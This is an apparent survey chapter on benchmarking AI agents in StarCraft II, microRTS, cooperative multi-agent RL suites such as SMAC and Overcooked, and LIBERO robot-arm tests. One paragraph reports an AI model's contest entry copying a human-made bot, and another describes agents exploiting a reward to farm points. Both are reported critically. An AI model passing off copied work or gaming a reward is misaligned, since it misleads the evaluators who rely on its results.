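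Skipping matches made the ranking only slightly less accurate in the one full check on real games. In an earlier chess tournament of 18 models, the method used 1,462 of 6,120 games and put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. A bigger limitation is that the method assumes each model has a single strength. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart, but Opus won most of their board-game match-ups and Sol won at poker and bargaining. The separate game results are therefore more useful for choosing between them for a particular task.

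### Language-model agents in StarCraft II

Language models play StarCraft II under different setups, so their results are not directly comparable. *Orak* (2025) pauses the game while the model generates its response, which removes the time pressure. It also scores models by the difference in army size at the end of the game, not by wins. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) supports all three races, detailed control of units and matches between agents, a combination missing from the earlier benchmarks it lists.

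Most tests in StarCraft II use the game's built-in opponents, which have ten difficulty levels. The top three cheat with extra resources or vision, so level 7 is the strongest fair one. At that level, *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) let a small language model predict the next few seconds of play, and its win rate over 100 games rose from 5% to 23%. The level names can mislead, because that paper calls level 7 "VeryHard", while others call it "Elite" and use "Very Hard" for level 6.

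*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined a fast model that chooses actions in about 0.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, which makes longer-term plans. The game kept running while the models worked. The system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, at an average model cost of $3.71 per game, and lost its only game at level 8. Two of the wins were at level 7, but they are little evidence of a high win rate there, because an agent that wins 23% of its games would win two in a row about 5% of the time.

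The strongest results come from programs that language models write in advance. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents the raw interface and an empty file, then tested the finished programs on 16 unseen combinations of map and seed. The programs made no calls to a language model during play. GPT-6 Astra produced three programs for the Elite level, which won 12, 16 and 16 games. At the highest cheating level, its three programs won 16, 5 and 12 games, while no program from Claude Fable 5 won any.

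These programs are strong, but their results don't place them on the same scale as AlphaStar. The raw interface allows more precise control than a human has, and Vinyals and colleagues warned in 2017 that the built-in opponents follow narrow rules that are easy to exploit. Astra's Elite programs won at most one game in six at the highest level, so success against one scripted opponent transferred poorly even to a harder scripted one.

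A contest for the original StarCraft showed that tests of written programs can also be distorted by copied code. Lane's *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's entry copied a human-made bot. IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) identifies it as Stardust, a leading bot from 2020. The organiser removed the copied code and said hours later that the repaired program could beat top entries. The copied version's score measured Stardust's strength, so such a benchmark needs a rule about outside code and a check that entrants follow it.

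### microRTS as an affordable substitute

microRTS is a small, open-source strategy game for research. Two players gather resources, build bases and fight on a grid, with all units acting at the same time. An ordinary computer can run many games quickly, which puts repeated training runs within reach of a university group. The *MicroRTS LLM Competition* of 2026 uses maps of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares and scores each entry against six reference programs. Some of these simply build one type of unit and attack early.

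microRTS needs fewer resources than StarCraft because it is a simpler game. It has only a few types of unit, no camera and, in its usual form, no hidden areas. It also lacks StarCraft's large population of skilled human players, so there is no similar human standard for judging a high score. The competition's benchmark score counts only matches against six fixed programs, not matches between entrants, so it doesn't measure strength against opponents that adapt. microRTS is suitable for comparing training methods, but testing claims about scouting or deception requires a version with hidden information.

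Researchers who need the real game can also reduce its scope. *Two-Bridge* (2026) offers an open set of StarCraft II maps for studying strategy, and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge keeps only small battles between teams of units.

### What a win over experts shows

A win over experts shows that a system can reach their level under the conditions of the match. OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG is weak statistical evidence that it was the better team, because a team facing an equal opponent would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The thousands of public games make a lucky result much less plausible. AlphaStar's rating is based on more varied opposition, with 90 games per race over its last two stages. But ranking above 99.8% of ranked players doesn't show that it was better than the best professionals, and neither system's results show how it would fare against experts who had months to study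 it.

Few laboratories could repeat either project. AlphaStar's final league trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 chips each, which equals 46 years on a single chip, not counting any failed experiments. OpenAI changed its agent, its code or the game version more than 20 times during training and carried the learned network over each time, so others have no fixed procedure to follow.

OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 agent from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, and the new agent beat the first in more than 98% of games. This is good evidence that the method didn't depend on the long and accidental history of the first run. But it was one run by the same laboratory, with the code and settings already worked out. An outside group would also need the same version of the game, because the publisher periodically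 changes the rules and heroes. OpenAI moved its agent to a different version eight days before the match with OG.

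## Checking whether team benchmarks require teamwork

AlphaStar commanded its whole army as a single player, and OpenAI Five's heroes all received everything their team could see. In other teams, such as groups of drones or self-driving cars, each member may have to act on only what its own sensors detect. Benchmarks for this kind of teamwork give each agent private observations and reward the team as a whole. But researchers have found that on several popular benchmarks, agents can do well without remembering anything, and on some while seeing almost nothing. A high score on these benchmarks may therefore not show that the agents can cope with hidden information and coordinate.

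### One reward, several partial views

The usual description of such a problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, agent $i$ receives its own observation $o^i$ and chooses an action $a^i$. The next state and the reward depend on the actions of all $n$ agents together:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n), \qquad R(s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$$

There is only one reward, which all the agents share. Each agent's policy can use only that agent's record:

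$$\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i, o^i)$$

Here $\tau^i$ stands for everything agent $i$ has observed and done up to the previous step.

A team member must remember what it has seen and also work out what the others know and will do. In one small task, a speaker sees which landmark is the goal but can't move. A listener that can move receives only a short message, so the speaker has to make the message useful and the listener has to interpret it.

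These problems are extremely hard in the worst case. They are complete for the complexity class NEXP, so no algorithm can solve all of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size. A particular benchmark may still be easy, because this result only describes the worst case.

Most methods rely on centralized training with decentralized execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and the full state. Afterwards, each agent's policy must act only on what that agent has observed. QMIX estimates a value for each agent's action and combines these into a value for the team. Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action. MAPPO trains the policies with PPO and a critic network that estimates future return from the full state. IPPO gives each agent a separate critic that uses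 only that agent's observations.

### Battles against an enemy that follows one order

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark of this type, usually called SMAC. It has 14 small StarCraft II battles without bases or mining. The software contains more maps, which is probably why some papers count 23. Each unit on the learning side has its own agent, which sees units within a radius of 9 and can attack within a radius of 6. The agent cannot tell a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. The team wins by killing every enemy before time runs out, and the main score is the win rate.

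Some battles are even, and others give the enemy extra units. A few require a particular tactic. In one, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, have to keep retreating from five Zealots, which fight at close range. In another, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy in SMAC as the game's built-in AI. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy's behaviour looked simple. They ran random agents on three maps with a fixed seed and found that changing the AI's difficulty level left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places. The rewards also stayed the same when they removed the AI player altogether. The enemy units were apparently following a single order in the map file, to march to a certain point and attack anything on the way. Agents reported to beat SMAC's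 "very difficult" AI have therefore only beaten units following that order.

The training reward also needs care. It counts damage, with bonuses for kills and for winning, and the designers scaled it so that a full victory is worth about 20. In SMAC, the reward falls when an enemy heals. Michalski and colleagues thought this was a mistake and left it out of their lightweight copy of the benchmark. On a map where the enemy has a medic, a MAPPO team then learned to kill the medic last, so that the medic would heal the other enemies and the team could damage them again. Its return averaged 24.63. Because teams can earn points that the designers didn't intend, as the boat in CoastRunners did, a paper should report win rates alongside returns.

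### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether SMAC requires agents to use their observations at all. They trained MAPPO and QMIX normally, then trained open-loop versions whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity. The open-loop versions could still use the full state during training, as centralized training allows. They ran open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO hadn't completely solved.

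| Map | Battle | Open-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | Same as the ordinary policy |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side | Same as the ordinary policy |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines against 30 | Much worse, but still a high win rate |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing; QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines against 6 | No good policy |
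| corridor | 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | No good policy |

Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the ordinary ones. But at least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on every map except four: the last two in the table, plus 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

If a battle always unfolds in the same way, a fixed list of moves for each unit can win it, as in Atari games without sticky actions. Hiding information from the agents then makes no difference, because the list doesn't depend on what they observe. SMAC isn't perfectly deterministic, but on many maps it is close enough for such a list to work.

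A high win rate on these maps is therefore no evidence that a method handles hidden information. Ordinary agents may still use their observations, even though they could win without them. SMAC does still test whether an algorithm can discover a sequence of actions in which the units concentrate their fire or retreat at the right moment.

The open-loop agents still had some information about the battle. SMAC gives agents a list of the actions that are currently legal, and an attack is legal only if the target is in range. Ellis and colleagues say they removed this list only in a later experiment, so the open-loop agents presumably still had it. An agent that prefers to attack enemy 3 but moves forward when it can't is reacting to the battle, if only slightly.

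In a second test, the researchers hid all features of the state and observations and tried to predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates. For most of the episode, the error was only 5–10% of the average value. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop wins, because future return can be easy to predict even when the right action depends on an agent's observations.

### Random teams, hidden enemies and varied opponents

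SMACv2 draws new unit types and starting positions for every episode, which makes a memorized list of actions useless. Either the two sides start in mirrored positions, or the enemy surrounds the team from four directions. Units also have different sight and attack ranges, close to those in the real game. The benchmark has 15 scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races. When Ellis and colleagues repeated the open-loop test, the open-loop policy couldn't learn a good strategy on any map, which is good evidence that the change worked.

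The new maps were also hard for ordinary agents. They won roughly half of the battles with equal numbers, but very few when their 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so MAPPO's access to the full state during training apparently helped it very little.

Random teams force agents to use their observations, but not to rely on each other. For that, an agent must see something relevant to a teammate that the teammate can't see or infer. Ellis and colleagues call this *meaningful* partial observability, and they added it in a separate extension with six units against five. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it as usual. Every other agent has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the episode, and the recommended value is $p = 0$. The agents can't send each other messages, so the one that sees the enemy can inform the others only through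 its behaviour.

QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps with $p = 1$, where nothing is hidden in this way, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p = 0$. The comparison changes only who can see the enemy, so the difference directly measures how much that information matters. This difference appeared only after the researchers removed the list of legal actions, which would otherwise have revealed to an agent that an invisible enemy was within range. Researchers who claim that their agents share hidden information on SMACv2 should therefore report whether they used this extension.

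The opponent in SMACv2 still follows a script. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SMAC-Hard* that agents learn to exploit that script's weaknesses. Their version lets researchers edit the enemy's script, choose at random among several scripts or train the enemy too. It also includes a black-box test against scripts that the team never faced in training. The paper reports that established algorithms struggled against mixed opponents and transferred poorly to unseen ones.

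Later papers use SMAC-Hard in different ways. *MARPO* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates. *SLICR* (2026) adds opponents trained with three other algorithms and reports the number of enemies killed, which a team can raise without winning. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both a mixed-opponent SMAC-Hard and another version called SMAC-Hard+. The original SMAC also remains in use, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a standard testbed.

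All of these versions involve fighting, and they partly reward skill at surviving attacks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared methods on tasks without opponents, such as one where two agents have to push a large box at the same moment. They found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC or a football benchmark can do worse on such tasks than standard baselines. SMAC results alone are therefore not enough to choose an algorithm for robots that must cooperate in a warehouse.

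### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of checking to seven groups of tasks. For each scenario, they trained some agents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and others with an ordinary network that sees only the current observation. They used IPPO in every scenario and also MAPPO except where nothing was hidden from the agents, with ten seeds and separate tuning for each scenario. They compared the two kinds of network in pairs of runs with the same seed and algorithm. They counted memory as useful if it gave a statistically significant gain in return and the agents' actions depended on their history.

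| Group | Task | Memory helped in |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | Simple particles that signal or spread out over landmarks | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original battles | SMAC maps in a faster simulator | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style battles | Random teams and positions | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | One walking robot with its joints divided among agents | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Card game for two players | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | Shared kitchen where both cooks see everything | 0 of 5 |
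| OvercookedV2 | Shared kitchen with a limited view | 0 of 11 |

The agents' actions depended on history in all 37 scenarios, but memory helped in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track the past without gaining anything from it.

The 43% depends heavily on which scenarios are counted. OvercookedV2 makes up almost a third of the list, and nobody would expect memory to matter in the original Overcooked, where agents can see everything. Without the original game's five layouts, the share is 16 of 32, or 50%. The results for each group are more useful than the total because they vary so much.

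The audit also used measures from information theory. One of them, private information flow, is meant to show whether what agent $i$ knows matters for what agent $j$ does:

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = \frac{I(\tau^i, o^i;\ a^j \mid \tau^j, o^j)}{H(a^j \mid \tau^j, o^j)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about $j$'s next action that remains once we know $j$'s whole record. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we also know $i$'s record. If 1 bit of uncertainty remains and $i$'s record removes 0.2 bits, the measure is 0.2. Tessera and colleagues found values above their chance level in 26 scenarios.

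These values deserve little weight, because the exact answer should be zero for any team whose agents act separately. In the speaker task, the listener can act only on the message and its other observations. Once those are known, also knowing the goal doesn't help predict the listener's next move. The same is true of any agent whose policy uses only its own history and its own random choices.

Positive values must therefore come from the estimation, which uses limited samples and which the researchers acknowledge is biased. To correct for this, they shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and required the real estimate to exceed the average shuffled one. But shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own record, so it can't show whether the estimator fully accounted for that link. One of five layouts in Overcooked met the requirement, compared with nine of 11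 in OvercookedV2, whose designers had added hidden information. The measure may therefore reflect differences between teammates' observations, but it doesn't show how much private information matters.

A sounder measure leaves out $j$'s latest observation and tests whether $i$'s past helps to predict $j$'s next action, so it can include effects that $i$'s moves have through what $j$ has just seen. This dependence appeared in 30 scenarios, but it is a correlation, and two agents that react to the same event could produce it without responding to each other. Another measure looked for simultaneous actions that matched in ways the current observations didn't explain. Tessera and colleagues found such matches in 24 scenarios and warn that they may reflect a rigid habit.

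### What trained agents can't prove

In all of these tests, success is stronger evidence than failure. A win by an open-loop team proves that open-loop play can win, but a loss doesn't prove that it can't, because a better algorithm might have found a winning sequence. For example, anyone who had tested only MAPPO on the battle against 64 Zerglings would have wrongly concluded that the battle requires observations.

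The memory comparison has the same weakness. In principle, an agent with memory can always do at least as well as one without, since it can ignore what it remembers. Yet on MaBrax's four-legged robot, the recurrent agents' median return was about 1,000 points lower, which shows that the recurrent network was harder to train. In one OvercookedV2 layout, memory raised the median return by about 31 points, but the runs varied too much for the gain to be significant. Memory may well help in some of the cases that the table marks "no significant gain".

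The clearest warning comes from Hanabi, a game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other clues about which cards to play. Memory raised the score by only 0.28 points out of a possible 25. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) took a similar result to mean that agents can solve the task without any history. The 2026 paper is more careful and says that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory. The agents in the 2025 study could also see the entire discard pile, so they did not need to remember it.

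A gain from memory can also be misleading. Memory helped on all nine SMAX battles, including several maps on which open-loop policies do well in the original SMAC. One possible explanation is that a recurrent network can count steps. If a fixed sequence of actions wins, it helps to know how far the battle has gone, and an agent may not be able to tell this from the current observation alone. Memory would then help the agent keep track of time without helping it infer anything hidden.

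### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only among themselves. The 2025 study showed this with a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict everyone else's. Agents with a memory and a view of their neighbours' last actions scored 9.97. Completely blind agents scored about 9, because the team had settled on fixed patterns that were easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed different patterns, every type of agent's score fell to between 4 and 5.

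They then trained new agents alongside such programs, which began each episode at a random point in their cycle. Agents with memory learned to predict the programs, while blind agents failed. The same kind of network could therefore use its memory when the task required it.

A system that works with people must cope with partners it didn't train with. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, and they usually test it with cross-play, by pairing agents from separate training runs. Most of this work has used Hanabi, where players have to guess why a partner gave a particular clue. But Hanabi requires long training runs. Agents in the audit trained on it for 10 billion steps, compared with 10 million on SMAX. Hanabi also offers only one complex setting, so it is hard to tell which part of the game caused a failure.

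Overcooked is easier to interpret. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, put ingredients in a pot and deliver soup. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents do so badly with new partners. They suspected that the agents were ending up in situations they had never seen, rather than disagreeing about strategy.

A small guessing game shows the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, whether the bulb's number is odd or even reveals the animal, so Bob could be right every time without agreeing on a button with her. But if he trains with an Alice who always presses the same button, he learns about only two bulbs, one for each animal, and fails when a different Alice lights another. If he trains with random button presses,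 he plays perfectly with any Alice.

To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately, had every pair play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with itself again, starting from these saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times. No two agents trained together, so they couldn't develop shared habits.

| Layout | Normal training: own partner / new partner | Varied starts: own partner / new partner |
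|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents have seen enough situations, and that it is unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers. The results support this for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8, but less clearly for Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. The saved states also came from games with the partners used in the test, so the new scores don't show how well the agents would play with other partners.

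OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and draws a recipe at random. The recipe appears on a sign that only a nearby cook can read, so in some layouts one cook knows the recipe and the other has to prepare it. In the "grounded" layouts, the first cook can press a button that displays the recipe to both, for a small reward penalty. Agents that train together avoid the penalty by inventing a code that a new partner doesn't know, such as putting a certain ingredient on a counter.

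In the simpler grounded layout, normally trained agents scored 154 with their own partner and −55 with a new one. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. Experience of more situations no longer solved the problem, so the change to the benchmark worked in this layout. But in one layout where a cook has to infer the recipe by watching the other, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112.

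The gap between the two scores can mislead, like the generalization gap on Procgen, so a paper should report both scores. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of different partners, had a gap of only 22 points in the simpler grounded layout. Its score with new partners, 46, was the best of the four methods, but it scored just 64 with its own partner, less than half as much as normal training did.

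The audit found that memory helped in none of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, but it tested agents with the partners they had trained with. OvercookedV2 is meant for testing agents with new partners, so this finding doesn't contradict the points above.

### Running the tests on a new benchmark

Anyone considering a team benchmark can run these checks with ordinary training code. Each check needs another set of training runs, except cross-play, which can reuse agents that are already trained.

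1. **Hide the observations.** Give each policy only its identity and the time step, and train it from scratch. Blanking the observations of a finished policy isn't enough, because that policy never had a chance to learn without them. Keep the training budget and tuning effort the same, and try at least two algorithms. If the environment supplies a list of legal actions, run the test with and without it where possible. A score close to that of the ordinary agents means that the benchmark can't support claims about hidden information.

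2. **Remove the memory.** Train recurrent and ordinary networks on the same observations and give both the time step, so that memory can't win merely by counting. Tune each separately and pair the runs by seed. With four pairs, the test that Tessera and colleagues used can't reach their 5% threshold even if memory wins every time, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. Five wins out of five give 1/32. Before concluding that memory is unnecessary, check that the recurrent agent can solve a small task that clearly requires it.

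3. **Swap the partners.** Pair agents from different seeds and compare their scores with those of the original teams. Ten two-player agents give 90 new pairings if each agent plays both roles. A large drop matters if the finished system will meet people or other companies' software. It matters much less if the same team will always work together.

4. **Hide only the teammates.** Leave everything else visible and train again. Ellis and colleagues used a similar mask when they predicted value estimates on SMACv2, and hiding all information about allies made the predictions clearly worse. If agents that can't see their teammates score as well as those that can, the task may still need several workers, but it doesn't require them to watch one another.

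## Testing robot arms that act from camera images

A robot arm has to find objects in camera images and move them without dropping them. Researchers usually score it by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task. On LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for such arms, the best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. When researchers moved the objects, the camera or the robot, success rates fell sharply, in some tests to zero.

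### From two cameras to a bowl on a plate

One LIBERO task is to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. The arm is a simulated Franka Panda, a type common in research laboratories. A fixed camera shows the table, and a camera on the wrist shows what is in front of the gripper. The policy typically receives both images, the written instruction and the arm's reported pose. It returns seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. A controller turns these numbers into joint movements.

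Most policies tested this way are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many predict a "chunk" of several actions at once, which the robot carries out before the model processes new camera images.

The arm takes 20 actions per second and has 220 actions, or 11 seconds, for this task. A program checks the exact simulated positions, which the policy never receives, and records a success if the bowl reaches the plate in time. A bowl that slips out of the gripper just above the plate counts the same as one the arm never touched, so someone has to watch the failures to learn their cause. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-RIG* for a task in which the arm puts a mug in a microwave. With oversized rubber pads on the gripper, the arm still grasped the mug but dropped it on the way.

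### Five suites and two ways to train

*RLBench* (2019) and the four other suites in this table simulate robot arms, but they differ in what the policy observes and how it usually learns.

| Suite | Tasks | Observations | Reward | Usual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench | 100, from reaching a target to putting a tray in an oven | Colour and depth images, arm state | 1 for success | Imitating demonstrations from a motion planner |
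| Meta-World | 50, such as opening a drawer | Exact positions of hand and objects | Rises as the arm makes progress | Reinforcement learning |
| robosuite | 9 in version 1.0, some with two arms | Exact state or images | Progress or success only | Either |
| ManiSkill | Picking, stacking, inserting and others, depending on version | Exact state, images with depth, or 3D points | Progress or success only | Either |
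| LIBERO | 130, of which most papers test 40 | Two camera images, arm state, instruction | 1 for success | Imitating 50 human demonstrations per task |

Meta-World's standard observations contain no images, so a high score on it is not evidence that a policy can act from camera input. Meta-World's reward functions have also changed between versions. ManiSkill's third version runs many simulations at once on a graphics processor, which suits reinforcement learning because training takes many attempts.

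Most vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitation. OpenVLA, an open model, was trained first on more than 970,000 recorded robot attempts and then on demonstrations of the test tasks. Its LIBERO score therefore depends on its data and network design, and is poor evidence for or against any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

RIPT-VLA is built by training OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate variant of OpenVLA, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training includes several attempts from each starting situation. Situations in which all attempts succeed or all fail are discarded, because equal results don't show which actions were better. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 97.5% for RIPT-VLA and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT on the original benchmark, and 68.4% and 69.6% on a harder version. The extra training in the original scenes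 evidently didn't prepare the model for changed ones.

### What 45 successes in 50 attempts show

A success rate measured on a few attempts is uncertain. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true success rates that fit the result. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

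where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 45 successes in 50 attempts, this gives about 79% to 96%. A rival with 47 successes could easily be no better. For 450 successes in 500 attempts, the interval is 87% to 92%.

LIBERO's usual 500 attempts, however, are made up of 50 at each of ten tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a policy always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth. It scores 450 out of 500, but as evidence of how often it would succeed on new tasks of the same kind, that score is closer to nine successes in ten attempts. The Wilson interval for nine in ten is 60% to 98%.

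Cui and colleagues show the same effect in real data. One average over 168,000 attempts at 40 tasks had an interval of 76.5% to 76.9% when every attempt was treated as independent. The interval was about 12 times wider, 74.2% to 78.9%, when the task was treated as the independent unit. More attempts at the same 40 tasks would do little to narrow this wider interval, so a benchmark meant to predict performance on new tasks benefits more from adding tasks than from repeating them.

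### Moving the objects and changing the words

The standard LIBERO test gives a model the same tasks it trained on, with barely visible changes to the starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, under larger changes, with 50 attempts per task. Success rates above 90% fell to zero or close to it when the objects were in new places or the task itself changed.

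One model kept reaching for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and carried out its usual movement even when the instruction was a string of random letters. New object colours, paraphrased instructions and new backgrounds hurt performance less, though their effect varied by model. When the researchers moved objects, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ scored zero.

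Fei and colleagues tested ten models and variants with seven kinds of change. Four of the changes appear here for five of the models, with success rates in per cent:

| Model | Original | Camera view | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
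| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Fei and colleagues report that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes, but some of the camera changes were large, moving the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubling its distance. The wrist camera helped a lot, probably because it moves with the hand and still shows the object when the fixed camera has moved.

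Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 test cases for LIBERO-Plus and removed those that all or most of the models solved, which left 10,030. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but a model's total score doesn't show how often it would succeed under typical changes of these kinds.

The same study concludes that the models tend to ignore instructions completely, and some of its evidence is strong. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on a group of tasks that involve picking up different objects. When the instruction named tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the model still usually reached for the soup, and its success rate fell nearly to zero.

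But rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, so the text does affect what the models do, even though they often fail to follow it. The effect was even larger in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), where adding distracting text to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to less than 1%.

### Changing only the robot

Cui and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed 11 properties of the robot's hardware and setup, including the cameras, the controller, the table height and the gripper pads. Each change had five levels of severity. They tested nine models, one of them only on the longest tasks, and ran 500 attempts per condition and 881,500 in total. For the other eight models, the average success rate fell from 93.2% with the normal setup to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels.

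At the first level, the camera turns by 2 degrees or the robot's base moves by 1 cm and turns by 2 degrees. The average loss there was less than two points, so these models can tolerate slight errors in setup. The larger changes affected different models in different ways, as these success rates show (in per cent, averaged over the five levels):

| Model | Normal setup | Scene camera moved | Commands rotated | Control rate changed | Average of all changes |
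|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 41.9 | 80.8 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 29.5 | 96.8 | 55.7 | 71.0 |

X-VLA had the best score with the normal setup but came sixth of eight when the setup was changed. It was barely affected by rotated commands, a fault that occurs when the camera and arm are badly calibrated. X-VLA outputs a target position for the hand, while the other models output how far to move it from its current position. With a fixed target, the arm can keep correcting the remaining error. X-VLA's training data also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the fixed target is the cause.

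At a control rate of 20 actions per second, the hand covers only about 17% of the distance each action specifies before the next one arrives, so the models learn to specify much larger movements than they need. At five actions per second, the hand has time to cover 64% of the distance, so it overshoots. Average success at that rate was 15%.

OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT trained further on scenes like those in LIBERO-Plus. It did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera moved, but was no more than two points better on any change it had not been trained on. A benchmark that changed only camera views would have made it look generally robust.

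The studies found different effects from errors in the arm's reported pose. Cui and colleagues found no effect on average, even though the reported position was off by several centimetres at the highest error level. Chen and colleagues tested seven models in 93,800 attempts, and noise in the reported hand pose cut every model's normal success rate by about half or more. Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The two studies may have used different amounts or kinds of noise, or connected the models to the simulator differently. Finding out would require testing both versions of the fault on the same trained model.

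### Which changes are fair?

A fair test must leave the task possible, and a robot can't succeed if its goal object is outside every camera image. Cui and colleagues checked that tasks were still possible with rotated commands by replaying human demonstrations with the rotation corrected. The replays succeeded about as often as on the normal setup, which shows that a controller that corrected for the rotation could do the tasks. In about 5% of the attempts with changed cameras, a goal object never appeared in the altered view. Cui and colleagues published a list of these attempts but kept them in the scores. These attempts don't explain the largest drops in success, because OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of attempts in one condition where the goal was always visible.

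The policy also needs enough information to identify the goal. The formula that Zhou and colleagues give for a changed task alters the goal but not the instruction, so a policy tested that way could not tell what the new goal was. Their description of the redesigned tasks suggests that the formula is a slip, but anyone who reimplements the benchmark should make sure that the instruction matches the success check.

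Tests with blank instructions or missing objects don't meet these conditions, but they are useful for diagnosis. If a policy does just as well without an instruction, its normal score isn't evidence that it understands language. Researchers should report such results separately, because a task like picking up a missing bottle can't be done correctly.

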